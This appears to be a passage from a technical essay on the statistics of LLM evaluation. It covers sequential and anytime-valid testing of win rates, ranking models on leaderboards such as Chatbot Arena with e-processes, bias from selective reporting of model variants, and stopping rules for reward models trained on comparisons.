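*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, for certain binary comparisons and a large enough budget, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones. A developer who wants to estimate a win rate should therefore start with one rater per prompt, and add raters only if prompts are expensive or they want to study the disagreement between raters.

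### The price of looking early

The analyst can save some of these judgments by looking at the results before the end, but must then demand stronger evidence at each look. A group sequential design fixes a small number of looks in advance and sets thresholds that keep the overall false positive rate at α. Pocock's 1977 version uses the same z-statistic threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version starts with a very strict threshold and ends with one almost as lenient as that of an ordinary test.

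The table gives the number of wins that either model needs at each look, with looks after every 200 judgments up to 1,000. The first three columns of thresholds use the normal approximation.

| Judgments so far | One look at the end | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | – | 118 | 133 | 124 |
| 400 | – | 225 | 233 | 234 |
| 600 | – | 330 | 333 | 343 |
| 800 | – | 435 | 433 | 450 |
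| 1,000 | 531 | 539 | 533 | 556 |

With equally spaced looks, the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires the same lead at every look, here 66 votes. A lead that large is very unusual after 200 judgments (133 wins) but modest after 1,000 (533 wins). Pocock's rule makes it much easier to stop early but requires 539 wins at the end, compared with 531 for a single look. The uniform mixture requires 556 because it allows a look after every vote and lets the study continue past 1,000.

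Stricter thresholds mean that the study must be able to run longer if it is to keep the same power. For a margin of 0.06 and 90% power, the approximate requirements are:

| Design | Maximum judgments | Average if the margin is 0.06 | Average if the models are tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 731 | 731 | 731 |
| Pocock, five looks | 880 | 500 | 860 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 750 | 550 | 745 |
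| Anytime-valid bet tuned to a margin of 0.06 | 1,000 | 480 | 980 |
| Uniform mixture | 1,500 | 750 | almost 1,500 |

The tuned bet splits the starting capital between the two models and stakes 12% of each half on every judgment. On average it needs about as few judgments as Pocock's design, and the analyst can look at any time. But this depends on a good guess of the margin. If the true margin is 0.03, the capital tends not to grow, and the study will usually run to its maximum. The uniform mixture requires no guess, but at a margin of 0.06 it saves nothing on average and needs about twice the fixed sample in the worst case. It is more useful when the difference is unexpectedly large. At a win rate of 0.65, it stops after about 100 judgments on average, while the first look in Pocock's design comes after 176.

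These designs save little when the models are tied, unless the analyst adds a rule for futility or equivalence. In most ties, the evidence is never strong enough to declare a winner, so collection continues to the maximum. A developer who mostly compares nearly identical versions of a model could therefore buy more judgments with a sequential design than with a fixed sample.

The choice between Pocock's and O'Brien–Fleming's group sequential designs depends on the study's priorities. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) compares them for animal experiments with four looks at the data, using an index that weighs evidence against sample size. On this index, Pocock's design improved on a fixed sample by about 2% to 14%, and O'Brien–Fleming by up to 8%. For human feedback, O'Brien–Fleming has two advantages that the index may not reflect. Its maximum number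 of judgments is barely larger than for a fixed sample, and studies that stop early have more data than under Pocock's design, which limits how much the reported win rate overstates the true one.

Group sequential designs suit developers who buy judgments in batches, since the end of each batch is a natural time to analyze the results. If they add unplanned analyses because the result is nearly significant, the original thresholds no longer control the false positive rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains to medical statisticians that e-values don't require a planned schedule of analyses.

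Evaluating in stages can take longer overall, even as it reduces the number of items, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation of language models. A developer with 500 raters available on the same afternoon may prefer to use them all at once.

### Can anytime validity be free?

The larger samples in the table might suggest that the freedom to stop at any time always costs power. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that it doesn't. They use the forecast that turns any ordinary test into a martingale. For a test planned for *N* observations, its value after *n* of them is

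$$\phi_n = P(\text{the final test will reject}\mid\text{the first } n \text{ observations}),$$

assuming that the null hypothesis is true. This forecast is anytime-valid, and after *N* observations it gives the same verdict as the ordinary test, with the same power.

In one example, an ordinary test of 100 observations detects a real effect 91% of the time. The standard sequential test, which multiplies likelihood ratios, detects it 79% of the time within the same 100 observations, even when it uses the true size of the effect. If it has to estimate the size along the way, it detects the effect 47% of the time.

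A value between 0 and 1 is not a rejection. Suppose B has 90 wins after 150 judgments in the test of 200 that requires at least 115 wins. B then needs 25 of the remaining 50, which has probability 0.556 if its true win rate is 0.50. An analyst who stops here has $\phi_{150}=0.556$ and cannot declare B better. Koning and van Meer call this value progress towards a rejection, and show that the analyst can start a new test on new judgments at a significance level of 0.556 instead of 0.05 while the whole procedure keeps its original false positive rate. With votes, the test can sometimes reject early, because B's 115th win settles the outcome. But at a win rate of 0.60, that win comes after about 192 judgments on average, a saving of only 4%.

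Stopping early and carrying the evidence forward does not raise the false positive rate, but announcing a winner early can, if only slightly. In 1982, Gordon Lan and colleagues proposed rejecting the null hypothesis as soon as $\phi_n$ passes a level γ, such as 0.95, and showed that the false positive rate is then at most α/γ. Holmes and Walker (2026) develop this idea in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* by making the final test slightly stricter and using simulation to set γ exactly.

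In their main example, a test planned for about 500 observations stopped after 384 on average when the effect was real. Raising the maximum by 2%, to 510, gave a power of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary test and 0.44 for an e-process. The 0.44 understates what e-processes can do, since Koning and van Meer's figures of 79% and 47% show how much the result depends on the choice of bet. The method also requires fixing the maximum sample size beforehand. An analyst who reaches it without a result has no valid way to continue, while an e-process can run for as long as the developer pays for more judgments.

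Bets can also be sized for a limited number of judgments. Baas and ter Schure (2026), in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, study trials with yes-or-no outcomes, which are mathematically the same as votes for A or B. They choose each stake based on the current capital and the number of observations left, to either maximize power or minimize the average sample size. Exact calculations show that these designs are competitive with standard ones and outperform bets chosen for the fastest long-run growth of capital.

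*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that anytime-valid tests built from a sequence of e-values are formally equivalent to a family of medical designs that let researchers change the sample size midway. In practice, a developer has to decide whether to commit to a maximum number of judgments. If the budget is firm, a group sequential design or the Holmes and Walker method gives almost the full power of a fixed sample. An e-process is better when the budget may grow or the developer can't plan when to check the results.

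### Savings in three studies

**Machine translation.** Researchers in machine translation struggled to collect enough ratings before developers routinely collected votes on chatbots. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) used 4,004 comparisons of translation systems that Microsoft had accumulated over two years, each with about 1,200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. These samples were often too small to reliably detect the differences between systems. For translation from English to French, they were large enough to reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2 points.

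The researchers simulated early stopping by drawing ratings at random from each comparison, 1,000 times for each procedure. They planned three equally spaced looks and used Pocock's correction, which required a p-value below 0.0221 at each. In one version, they also stopped for futility if the p-value was above 0.5. Early stopping needed 990 ratings per comparison to match the average power of the fixed sample, 18% fewer than the fixed sample used. With three times the original budget, the efficiency gain was up to 27%.

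Part of the gain came from giving up on hard comparisons. When the researchers planned for 2,300 ratings and allowed both kinds of stopping, comparisons used about 1,200 on average. Compared with a fixed sample of 1,200, power was higher for moderate and large differences but lower for the smallest ones. This suits a company that tests many systems and cares little about tiny differences, but not one that must choose between two nearly equal systems.

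*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, published in October 2026, studies surveys in which people choose between two profiles with randomly varied attributes, such as two political candidates. These surveys resemble human feedback because each response is a choice between two options. In the paper's simulations of peeking, which ran to 2,500 respondents, the ordinary test's false positive rate was 35% for a single effect and 38% for a joint test of three effects. The anytime-valid test's rate stayed below 5% in both cases.

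The researchers then simulated studies with the effect sizes and samples typical of published work, stopping when the anytime-valid p-value fell to 0.05. For moderate effects and samples, at least half the studies often stopped early, and the average saving often exceeded 25% of the planned sample. Savings were largest when the planned sample was larger than needed. The method saved more than 20% on average when the true effect was 25% larger than planned for, and between 65% and 80% when it was two to three times larger. These savings partly reflect how oversized the original plan was.

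They also replayed a real survey of 18,021 people in 15 European countries about which asylum seekers should be allowed to stay. The effect of an applicant's reason for migrating was detectable after about 400 respondents, but the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800. At the end of the survey, ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, while the wider anytime-valid intervals excluded zero for 20. The evidence for the four effects on which they differed was marginal. A developer who measures preferences for several qualities at once should expect to detect some early and still be uncertain about others when the budget runs out.

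The paper also describes a hybrid rule that stops collecting judgments only when the interval both excludes zero and is narrow enough. This prevents a human feedback study from ending with a confirmed winner but almost no idea of how large its advantage is.

The third study, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), tests several stopping rules on a large scale, but with scores from an automated judge instead of human judgments. It uses the recorded answers of 206 models that interpret images and text. It applies Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, starting with 600 examples and adding 100 at a time, from a full benchmark of about 14,400.

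When two models differed by more than 2 points out of 100, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the whole benchmark without finding a winner. With a rule that stopped once the difference was clearly within 2 points, many of these close comparisons needed far fewer examples. In another test, the method checked whether a new model beat the current one by at least 2 points, and stopped once it had confirmed this or confirmation had become unlikely. It used 63% of the examples on average.

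Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Their method could use up to twelve times as many examples on a difficult pair, so this doesn't show that sequential testing gets more from the same data. A fixed sample of all 14,400 would have separated at least about as many pairs, but would have used many more examples overall. The fair conclusion is that the sequential method used few examples on easy pairs and kept the rest of the benchmark for hard ones. Ling and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that savings depend on difficulty, and that close models may need almost the full benchmark.

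## How can many models be ranked when the votes so far decide which pair is compared next?

A leaderboard with *M* models has *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Arena had 427 models in November 2026, which makes 90,951 pairs, so spreading its 9.2 million votes evenly would have given each pair only about 100. With 100 votes, a platform can reliably detect margins of about 0.16 or more, but neighbours in a ranking usually differ by much less. The platform therefore has to choose which pairs to show, and the obvious way is to base the choice on earlier votes.

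### Why close contests get more votes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote carries the most information about the difference between two scores when its outcome is hardest to predict. After *n* votes on a pair with win rate *p*, the standard error of the estimated difference in scores is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 votes, the standard error of the estimated score difference between two models is 0.20 if they are evenly matched and 0.33 if one wins 90% of the time. On the chess scale, these are about 35 and 58 points. If *p* is the probability that one model wins, *p*(1 − *p*) is the Fisher information of one vote. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* proposes using this information to choose pairs instead of choosing them at random. One version minimizes the variance of the estimated scores. Another maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which reduces the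 joint uncertainty about all the scores.

Chatbot Arena used a different rule when Chiang and colleagues described it in 2024. The platform chose pair *a* with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval:

$$P_t(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is its estimated variance. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400.

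To test the adaptive rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking. Estimating them to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. The rule probably helps less here because the Bradley–Terry model already combines information from many pairs through common opponents.

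The rule is designed to estimate win rates precisely, which is slightly different from finding the right order. Showing which model is better takes about 16 votes if the win rate is 0.90 and 26,300 if it is 0.51. A platform that wanted only the order could stop showing a pair with a 0.90 win rate almost at once.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

Sampling that depends on earlier votes biases ordinary averages, usually downward. Chatbot Arena corrected for this by giving each vote a weight of 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair. If a pair had a 2% chance of coming up, a win for its second model counted as 50, and every other outcome counted as zero. The expected contribution is

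$$P_t(a)\times\frac{1}{P_t(a)}\times p_a=p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the true win rate. The average of these contributions over a number of votes fixed in advance is therefore unbiased, even though earlier votes determined the probabilities.

The correction works only if every pair always has some chance of selection. It does not work for a rule that always gives the next vote to the current leader, because the other models then have no chance of selection. It also makes the estimates noisy for pairs that rarely appear. If someone stops collecting votes when the results look good, the estimates become biased again.

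Chiang and colleagues used the same weights to fit the Bradley–Terry scores, so that the ranking would not depend on which pairs the platform showed most often. This matters when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. A fit that weights the three pairs equally gives all three models the same score. If 80% of the votes compare A with B and the votes are not reweighted, A comes first, C second and B last. If most of the votes compared B with C instead, B would come first.

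The platform computed the intervals from "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model does not hold. Each model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. If the intervals are wide enough to have a 95% chance of covering all the true scores at once, there is at least a 95% chance that no model is given a worse rank than its true one. A model can easily be given a better rank, though. For example, if the intervals of the top five models all overlap, all five rank first.

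These intervals rely on a normal approximation at a single sample size, so their stated confidence does not hold for a company that checks every day until its model takes first place. Requiring a minimum number of votes before listing a model would prevent the most extreme early ratings, and it adds no bias because the requirement does not depend on who won. But it does not correct for repeated checks after the model is listed.

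When the gaps between the top models are small, a few votes can also change their order. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a method by Huang and colleagues for finding the votes that most affect a ranking. On most platforms they studied, removing less than 0.3% of the votes was enough to change the top model. In historical basketball data, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

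A lead that disappears when a small share of votes is removed may reflect only ordinary sampling error. In a contest between two models, if removing the 0.3% of votes most favourable to the leader erases its lead, its win rate is about 0.5015, which would be statistically significant only after more than 425,000 votes. On a platform with many models, however, 0.3% of all votes can be a large share of the votes between the top two.

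### How 20 models give 190 chances of error

Suppose 20 models are equally good, and an analyst collects a separate sample of fixed size for each of the 190 pairs. If the analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, an average of about 9.5 pairs will falsely show a difference. The chance that none will is $0.95^{190}$, or about 1 in 17,000.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of tests. The simplest way to keep it below α is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate error probabilities, so the correction works however the tests depend on one another. With 190 pairs and α = 0.05, each test must use a level of 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. For 90% power on a given pair, a fixed sample must then be about 2.3 times as large as for a single test at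 0.05.

Claiming only which model is best can need less correction than ranking them all. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of distributions and a fixed sample, an ordinary test of the winner against the runner-up is enough to support the claim that the winner is really the best. The winner leads every other model by at least as much as it leads the runner-up. This result does not help an analyst who wants to rank the other 19 models or who checks repeatedly.

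Correcting for the number of pairs compared does not account for checking the results repeatedly as data arrive. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 exam questions, using a standard correction for multiple comparisons. With a single planned check, 3.3% or 3.6% of runs produced a false claim, depending on the test. With 200 checks, the figures rose to 30% and 51%. The paper's own anytime-valid method produced a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

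### SERPANT: a bet for every pair

In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose SERPANT ("Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing"), a method that allows both adaptive sampling and repeated looks at the data.

For every ordered pair of models, SERPANT tests the hypothesis that the first is no better than the second. Twenty models give 380 hypotheses, two for each pair. Each hypothesis has its own e-process, which is like the money held by a gambler who bets on the first model whenever the platform shows that pair.

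Adaptive sampling does not make these bets unfair. Let *q* be the probability, given all earlier votes, that the platform shows a certain pair next. If the two models are tied, the gambler's expected capital after the next vote is

$$q\,K_n+(1-q)\,K_n=K_n.$$

The first term is the expected result of a fair bet, and the second covers the case where the platform shows another pair and the gambler stakes nothing. The value of *q* can depend on the past in any way, and can even be 0 or 1. SERPANT therefore doesn't need inverse weighting, as long as the platform chooses the pair before it knows how the rater will vote.

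**Error control over all pairs.** As Khosravi and Huo explain, SERPANT uses a Bonferroni correction over all ordered pairs. The analyst may declare one model better than another when the capital reaches

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{\alpha},$$

which is 7,600 for 20 models and α = 0.05. By Ville's inequality, a true hypothesis has at most a 1 in 7,600 chance of ever reaching this threshold. Adding up 380 such chances gives 5%. If no two models tie exactly, only one hypothesis in each pair is true, and the bound falls to 2.5%.

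The capital grows exponentially, so the number of votes needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. For a win rate of 0.60 and the best constant stake, reaching 20 takes about 150 votes on average, and reaching 7,600 takes about 440. With 40 models, the threshold would be 31,200, which takes about 510 votes, but the number of pairs would rise from 190 to 780. Most of the extra votes for a larger leaderboard therefore come from having more pairs to compare, and SERPANT's remaining steps reduce how many pairs need direct comparison.

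If the votes have established that A is better than B and B is better than C, SERPANT infers by transitivity that A is better than C. A full ranking of 20 models could therefore follow from only 19 direct claims, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, although these pairs are usually the most closely matched. The inference assumes that preferences contain no cycles. If they do, it can be wrong even when both direct claims are right.

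SERPANT chooses new comparisons much as a tournament does, using past outcomes to concentrate on models that are important and hard to distinguish. This can reduce the number of comparisons needed. For example, a knockout tournament finds a winner among 20 players in 19 matches, whereas a round robin needs 190. SERPANT also prunes, which means it stops collecting votes on comparisons that the evidence has already settled.

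Khosravi and Huo measured the value of a similar step on benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions. In their simulation, the goal was to determine whether each model belonged in the top three. Dropping each model as soon as its answer was clear used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models were tested until every answer was clear.

On recorded answers from 395 models to MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, this rule used 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the models were far from third place, so the rule dropped them almost immediately. On two other benchmarks, the twenty strongest models were so close that dropping models saved almost nothing.

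**Top-*k* selection.** A developer may only want to know which *k* models are best, and an analyst can use established claims about pairs to identify them without any further correction. To find the top five of 20, the analyst can include any model that is better than at least 15 others and exclude any that is worse than at least five. The same counting gives a range of possible ranks for each model. Of the 20, a model that is worse than two others and better than 11 must rank between third and ninth.

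### What limits the ranking in practice

The Bonferroni correction is somewhat stricter than necessary because some combinations of hypotheses are impossible. If A is no better than B and B is no better than C, A can't be better than C. Khosravi and Huo use this logic to test whole orderings of the models instead of separate pairs. In simulations with six models, their exact method established about 7% more true differences than the Bonferroni correction after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000.

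The choice of bet made a much bigger difference than refining the correction. For six models with accuracies from 0.50 to 0.60, a fixed stake of 25% established an average of 7.0 of the 15 differences after 20,000 questions, while a mixture of five stakes established 14.0. The fixed stake was too large for the closest pairs. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore use a mixture before refining the correction.

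Khosravi and Huo's method does not apply directly to votes. It needs a score for every model on every question. Average scores also always put the models in a consistent order, whereas votes between pairs can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In their results, the method had established half of the 190 pairwise differences among the twenty strongest models halfway through MMLU, enough to sort them into about three tiers. On a smaller benchmark of 1,172 questions, it had established almost none. A leaderboard that gives a separate rank to each of twenty leading models may therefore show much more detail than the data support.

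SERPANT's error control also depends on how the prompts arrive. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted SERPANT to ten simulated models that repeatedly answered the same 100 questions. The adaptation controlled errors when the questions were independent and alike, but it could make too many false claims when different questions favoured different models or when answers within a group of questions were related.

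This happens because two models can be equal over the whole benchmark while one has an advantage on the next question, which makes a bet on that question unfair. SERPANT is intended for prompts drawn independently from the same population, and this is not evidence that it fails in that setting. But a platform may not fit that setting if its visitors mainly ask coding questions on some days and mainly write stories on others.

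New models create another difficulty. As Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, each one adds a possible comparison with every model already on the leaderboard. In one experiment on exam questions, Kotawala compared models in neighbouring ranks. A fixed-sample test left four of the nine pairs unresolved, and an anytime-valid test left five.

Using the threshold of *M*(*M* − 1)/α requires knowing *M* from the start. If models keep arriving, the platform can divide α among future updates, as Gao and colleagues do when a leaderboard changes. For example, update number *v* could receive 0.05/(*v*(*v* + 1)), which gives 0.025 to the first update, about 0.008 to the second and about 0.000005 to the hundredth. The total would never exceed 0.05. A single comparison would need roughly three times as many votes at the hundredth update as at the first.

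### Finding only the best model

Best-arm identification is a bandit problem in which the experimenter wants only to find the source with the highest average, using as few draws as possible while keeping the probability of naming the wrong source at or below α. In human feedback, the sources could be 20 versions of a model, each compared with the same existing model A. The highest average would be the highest win rate against A.

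A standard stopping rule compares the leader with each rival. For each rival, the analyst first finds the win rates that make all the votes so far as probable as possible. The analyst then repeats the calculation under the restriction that the rival is at least as good as the leader, and divides the first probability by the second. A large ratio is strong evidence that the leader is better than that rival. Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann proved in 2016 that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst can safely stop once even the smallest ratio exceeds

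$$\frac{2t(K-1)}{\alpha},$$

where *t* is the total number of votes and *K* is the number of versions.

With 20 versions and 10,000 votes, this threshold is 7.6 million, compared with 7,600 for SERPANT. The thresholds apply to different quantities, so the first rule is not a thousand times stricter. Garivier and Kaufmann's ratio uses the win rates that best fit the votes already collected, which exaggerates the evidence, and the factor *t* corrects for this. SERPANT's gamblers must choose their stakes before each vote, so their capital doesn't need this correction.

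Best-arm identification is better suited to a developer who has to choose one version to release. Its sampling rules concentrate votes on the leader and its closest rivals, and don't try to settle whether the twelfth version is better than the thirteenth. An analyst using it who runs out of money before reaching the threshold cannot declare a winner, whereas SERPANT may already have established many differences between other models, and these all remain valid. According to Khosravi and Huo, existing algorithms that actively choose comparisons for a ranking also guarantee their answer only at their stopping time.

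When models are compared directly with each other, there may be no best model, because preferences can form a cycle in which every model loses to some other model. Research on this version of the ranking problem, known as dueling bandits, often assumes that one model beats all the others.

### When the best model depends on the prompt

A single ranking can also hide that one model is better at coding and another at medical questions. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) develop rankings that depend on the prompt and include a measure of uncertainty. They argue that people can choose the wrong model if they act on a difference that is not statistically meaningful.

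Nan Lu, Ethan Fang and Junwei Lu studied a similar problem in 2025, in which preferences arrive one at a time. Their method at first alternates between choosing at random and choosing the model that currently looks best for the given context, then always chooses the one that looks best. They prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples even though this sampling makes the data dependent, so an analyst can compute confidence intervals of the usual form.

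These intervals can be narrower than anytime-valid ones, and they describe how preferences vary with the context. But they are valid only if the sample is large and its size does not depend on the results. SERPANT lets the analyst stop at any time, but it compares models only over the whole population of prompts. The contextual intervals are more useful to a developer who has a fixed budget and wants to match models to prompts. For a public leaderboard that people watch every day, the anytime-valid guarantee matters more.

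### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that companies could gain an unfair advantage by publishing only their best result. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

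The platform replied that any company could submit models for testing before release, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. It also disputed the study's simulation of how much companies gained.

Open access addresses the complaint about unequal treatment, but picking the highest-scoring variant still biases the score upward. Arena's interval of ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes implies a standard error of about 5 points. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with that many votes each, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high, more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

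Real variants differ in quality, and choosing the best is a legitimate reason to test them. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 observed scores would be about 22 points above the average variant. About 18 of those points would reflect a better model and about 5 would be luck (the figures are rounded). The company would be right to release that variant, but the variant's rating would still be too high.

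Votes cast after release reduce the error if the platform adds them to the earlier ones. A rating that was 10 points too high after 4,273 votes would be only about 2 points too high once the model had 20,779 votes in total. The rating is therefore least reliable just after release, when it gets the most attention.

Khosravi and Huo note that an anytime-valid method's guarantee covers the choice of when to stop or report one evaluation, but not the choice of which variants to disclose. If a company computes a separate 95% confidence sequence for each of 27 variants, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one sequence ever misses the true value can be as high as 75%. If the company then publishes only the variant with the highest score, it is more likely to pick one whose interval is too high.

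The platform can restore the guarantee, but it has to include all the variants in the calculation, even if it does not publish their names. Adding 27 private variants to a leaderboard of 20 public models would raise SERPANT's threshold from 7,600 to 43,240, which requires only about a fifth more votes per pair.

A simpler solution, as with early stopping, is to base the rating on new votes alone. The company can use its own raters to choose a model and submit only that one. Or the platform can discard the votes from private testing when the model is released, but the model would need another 4,273 votes to get back to an interval of ±10 points.

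## When has a reward model been trained on enough comparisons?

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, whereas a leaderboard only needs one score for each model people have voted on. When to stop collecting comparisons therefore depends on what they imply about unseen answers. Theory gives a precise rule for one simple kind of reward model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features.

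### What one comparison adds

Suppose *d* numbers, such as accuracy and clarity, describe each answer. Write them as a list φ. The score is

$$r=\theta\cdot\phi=\theta_1\phi_1+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d,$$

where the developer knows the features and wants to learn the weights θ. If the features of two answers differ by *z*, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first answer a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot z})$ of winning. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of this comparison as

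$$I=p(1-p)\,zz^{\top},$$

a square table with $p(1-p)z_iz_j$ in row *i* and column *j*. The tables of independent comparisons add up, and a larger total means smaller standard errors. As in rankings, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) favours close contests. The feature differences enter as products, so doubling all of them quadruples the other factor. The most informative comparisons therefore pair answers that differ a lot but are hard to choose between.

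For example, suppose accuracy and clarity are each scored from 0 to 1, with true weights of 1.2 and 0.8. An accurate but unclear answer scores 1.2 and a clear but inaccurate one scores 0.8, so the accurate answer wins 60% of comparisons between them.

| Comparison | Feature difference | First answer wins | Information about the difference between the weights | Information about their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
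| Accurate against clear | (1, −1) | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Slightly more accurate against slightly clearer | (0.1, −0.1) | 51% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Accurate and clear against neither | (1, 1) | 88% | 0 | 0.105 |

After 100 comparisons of the accurate answer with the clear one, the standard error of the difference between the weights is 0.20. Reaching the same standard error with the slightly different answers would take nearly 10,000 comparisons, even though the raters are almost perfectly split on them. Neither kind of comparison measures the overall size of the weights, so the developer also needs lopsided comparisons like the one in the last row.

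Seeking even comparisons also conflicts with seeking large differences between answers, because a larger difference in quality makes the outcome more predictable. If only one feature matters and the developer can make the answers differ in it by any amount, a vote carries the most information when the better answer wins about 92% of the time. Choosing the most even comparisons is therefore good advice only among pairs whose features differ by similar amounts.

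### A region for the weights and a rule for stopping

The analyst can test lists of weights the same way as single win rates, by betting against every candidate list θ and keeping those against which the capital stays below 20. After each vote, the analyst multiplies the capital for each θ by the probability the gambler gave the actual outcome before the vote, divided by that outcome's probability under θ. As with rankings, the analyst may use earlier votes to choose the next pair.

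*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) builds regions this way and shows that better predictions by the gambler make the region smaller. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, instead spread the starting capital over all the weights that the analyst considers possible. They then derive a simpler region, which contains every θ that satisfies

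$$\ell_n(\hat\theta)-\ell_n(\theta)\le \ln\frac1\alpha+d\ln\frac{2eSL_n}{d}.$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the logarithm of the probability of all *n* votes, $\hat\theta$ is the list of weights that fits them best, and *S* is a known upper limit on the length of θ. $L_n$ limits how quickly $\ell_n$ can change with the weights, and grows in proportion to *n*. (The formula applies once there are more than a few votes.)

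In the two-feature example, with *S* = 2 and 1,000 votes, the right side is about 21. The usual large-sample limit for a single planned look is 3.0, so the region that is valid at all times is about 2.6 times as wide as the single-look region.

Gupta, Saha and Katariya (2021), in *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback*, give a stopping rule for finding the best of a given set of answers: stop when the same answer is best under every θ in the region. If the region contains the true weights, that answer must be the best one. So if the region contains the true weights at all times with probability at least 1 − α, the probability of choosing a wrong answer is at most α.

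Checking every θ is easier if the region is an ellipse. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, prove the guarantee for such a region under adaptive queries. The analyst stops when the leading answer *i* satisfies

$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi_i-\phi_j)>\sqrt{\beta_n\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)^{\top}A_n^{-1}(\phi_i-\phi_j)}$$

for every rival *j*. The left side is the estimated lead. On the right, $\beta_n$ is the limit from the formula of Lee and colleagues, and $A_n$ is the total information, reduced by a safety factor. The estimated lead must exceed the uncertainty about that particular lead, however uncertain the individual weights are.

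An even simpler ellipse uses only the features and ignores how lopsided the votes were. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this version because it is quick to update. However, it has to assume that every comparison is as uninformative as the most lopsided one possible. This multiplies the squared width by the largest possible value of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 57 if scores can differ by up to 4.

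Convenient formulas can require more votes. Suppose the only candidates are the accurate answer and the clear one, and raters keep splitting 60 to 40. The rule stops after about 1,040 votes with the formula of Lee and colleagues, compared with about 280 with the uniform mixture. With two features, a computer can calculate the gambler's average capital over all weights directly, which also reduces the requirement to about 280 votes. This calculation is impractical with thousands of features.

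### Dimension and shrinking gaps

Using features helps when there are many candidate answers. If two features describe each of a thousand answers, there are still only two weights to estimate, so a vote on one pair helps score all the others. The number of votes needed then depends mainly on the number of features and on Δ, the gap in score between the best answer and the runner-up.

Gupta and colleagues let raters choose the best of *K* answers at a time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their method needs at most about

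$$\frac{d^2}{K\Delta^2}$$

queries, up to a constant. They also prove that in some problems any method needs at least about $d/\Delta^2$. Halving the gap quadruples both quantities. Doubling the number of features quadruples the upper limit, and their simulations showed the same growth.

Even when the gap between the two leading answers is tiny, the developer doesn't always have to compare them directly. In one simulation with seven features, the best answer led the runner-up by only 0.0001, and their features were almost identical. Comparing them directly would have taken billions of votes. But the two differed mainly in one feature, and the method could learn that feature's weight from other answers that differed in it much more. It found the right answer after about 24,000 choices on average, compared with 181,000 when it selected answers at random.

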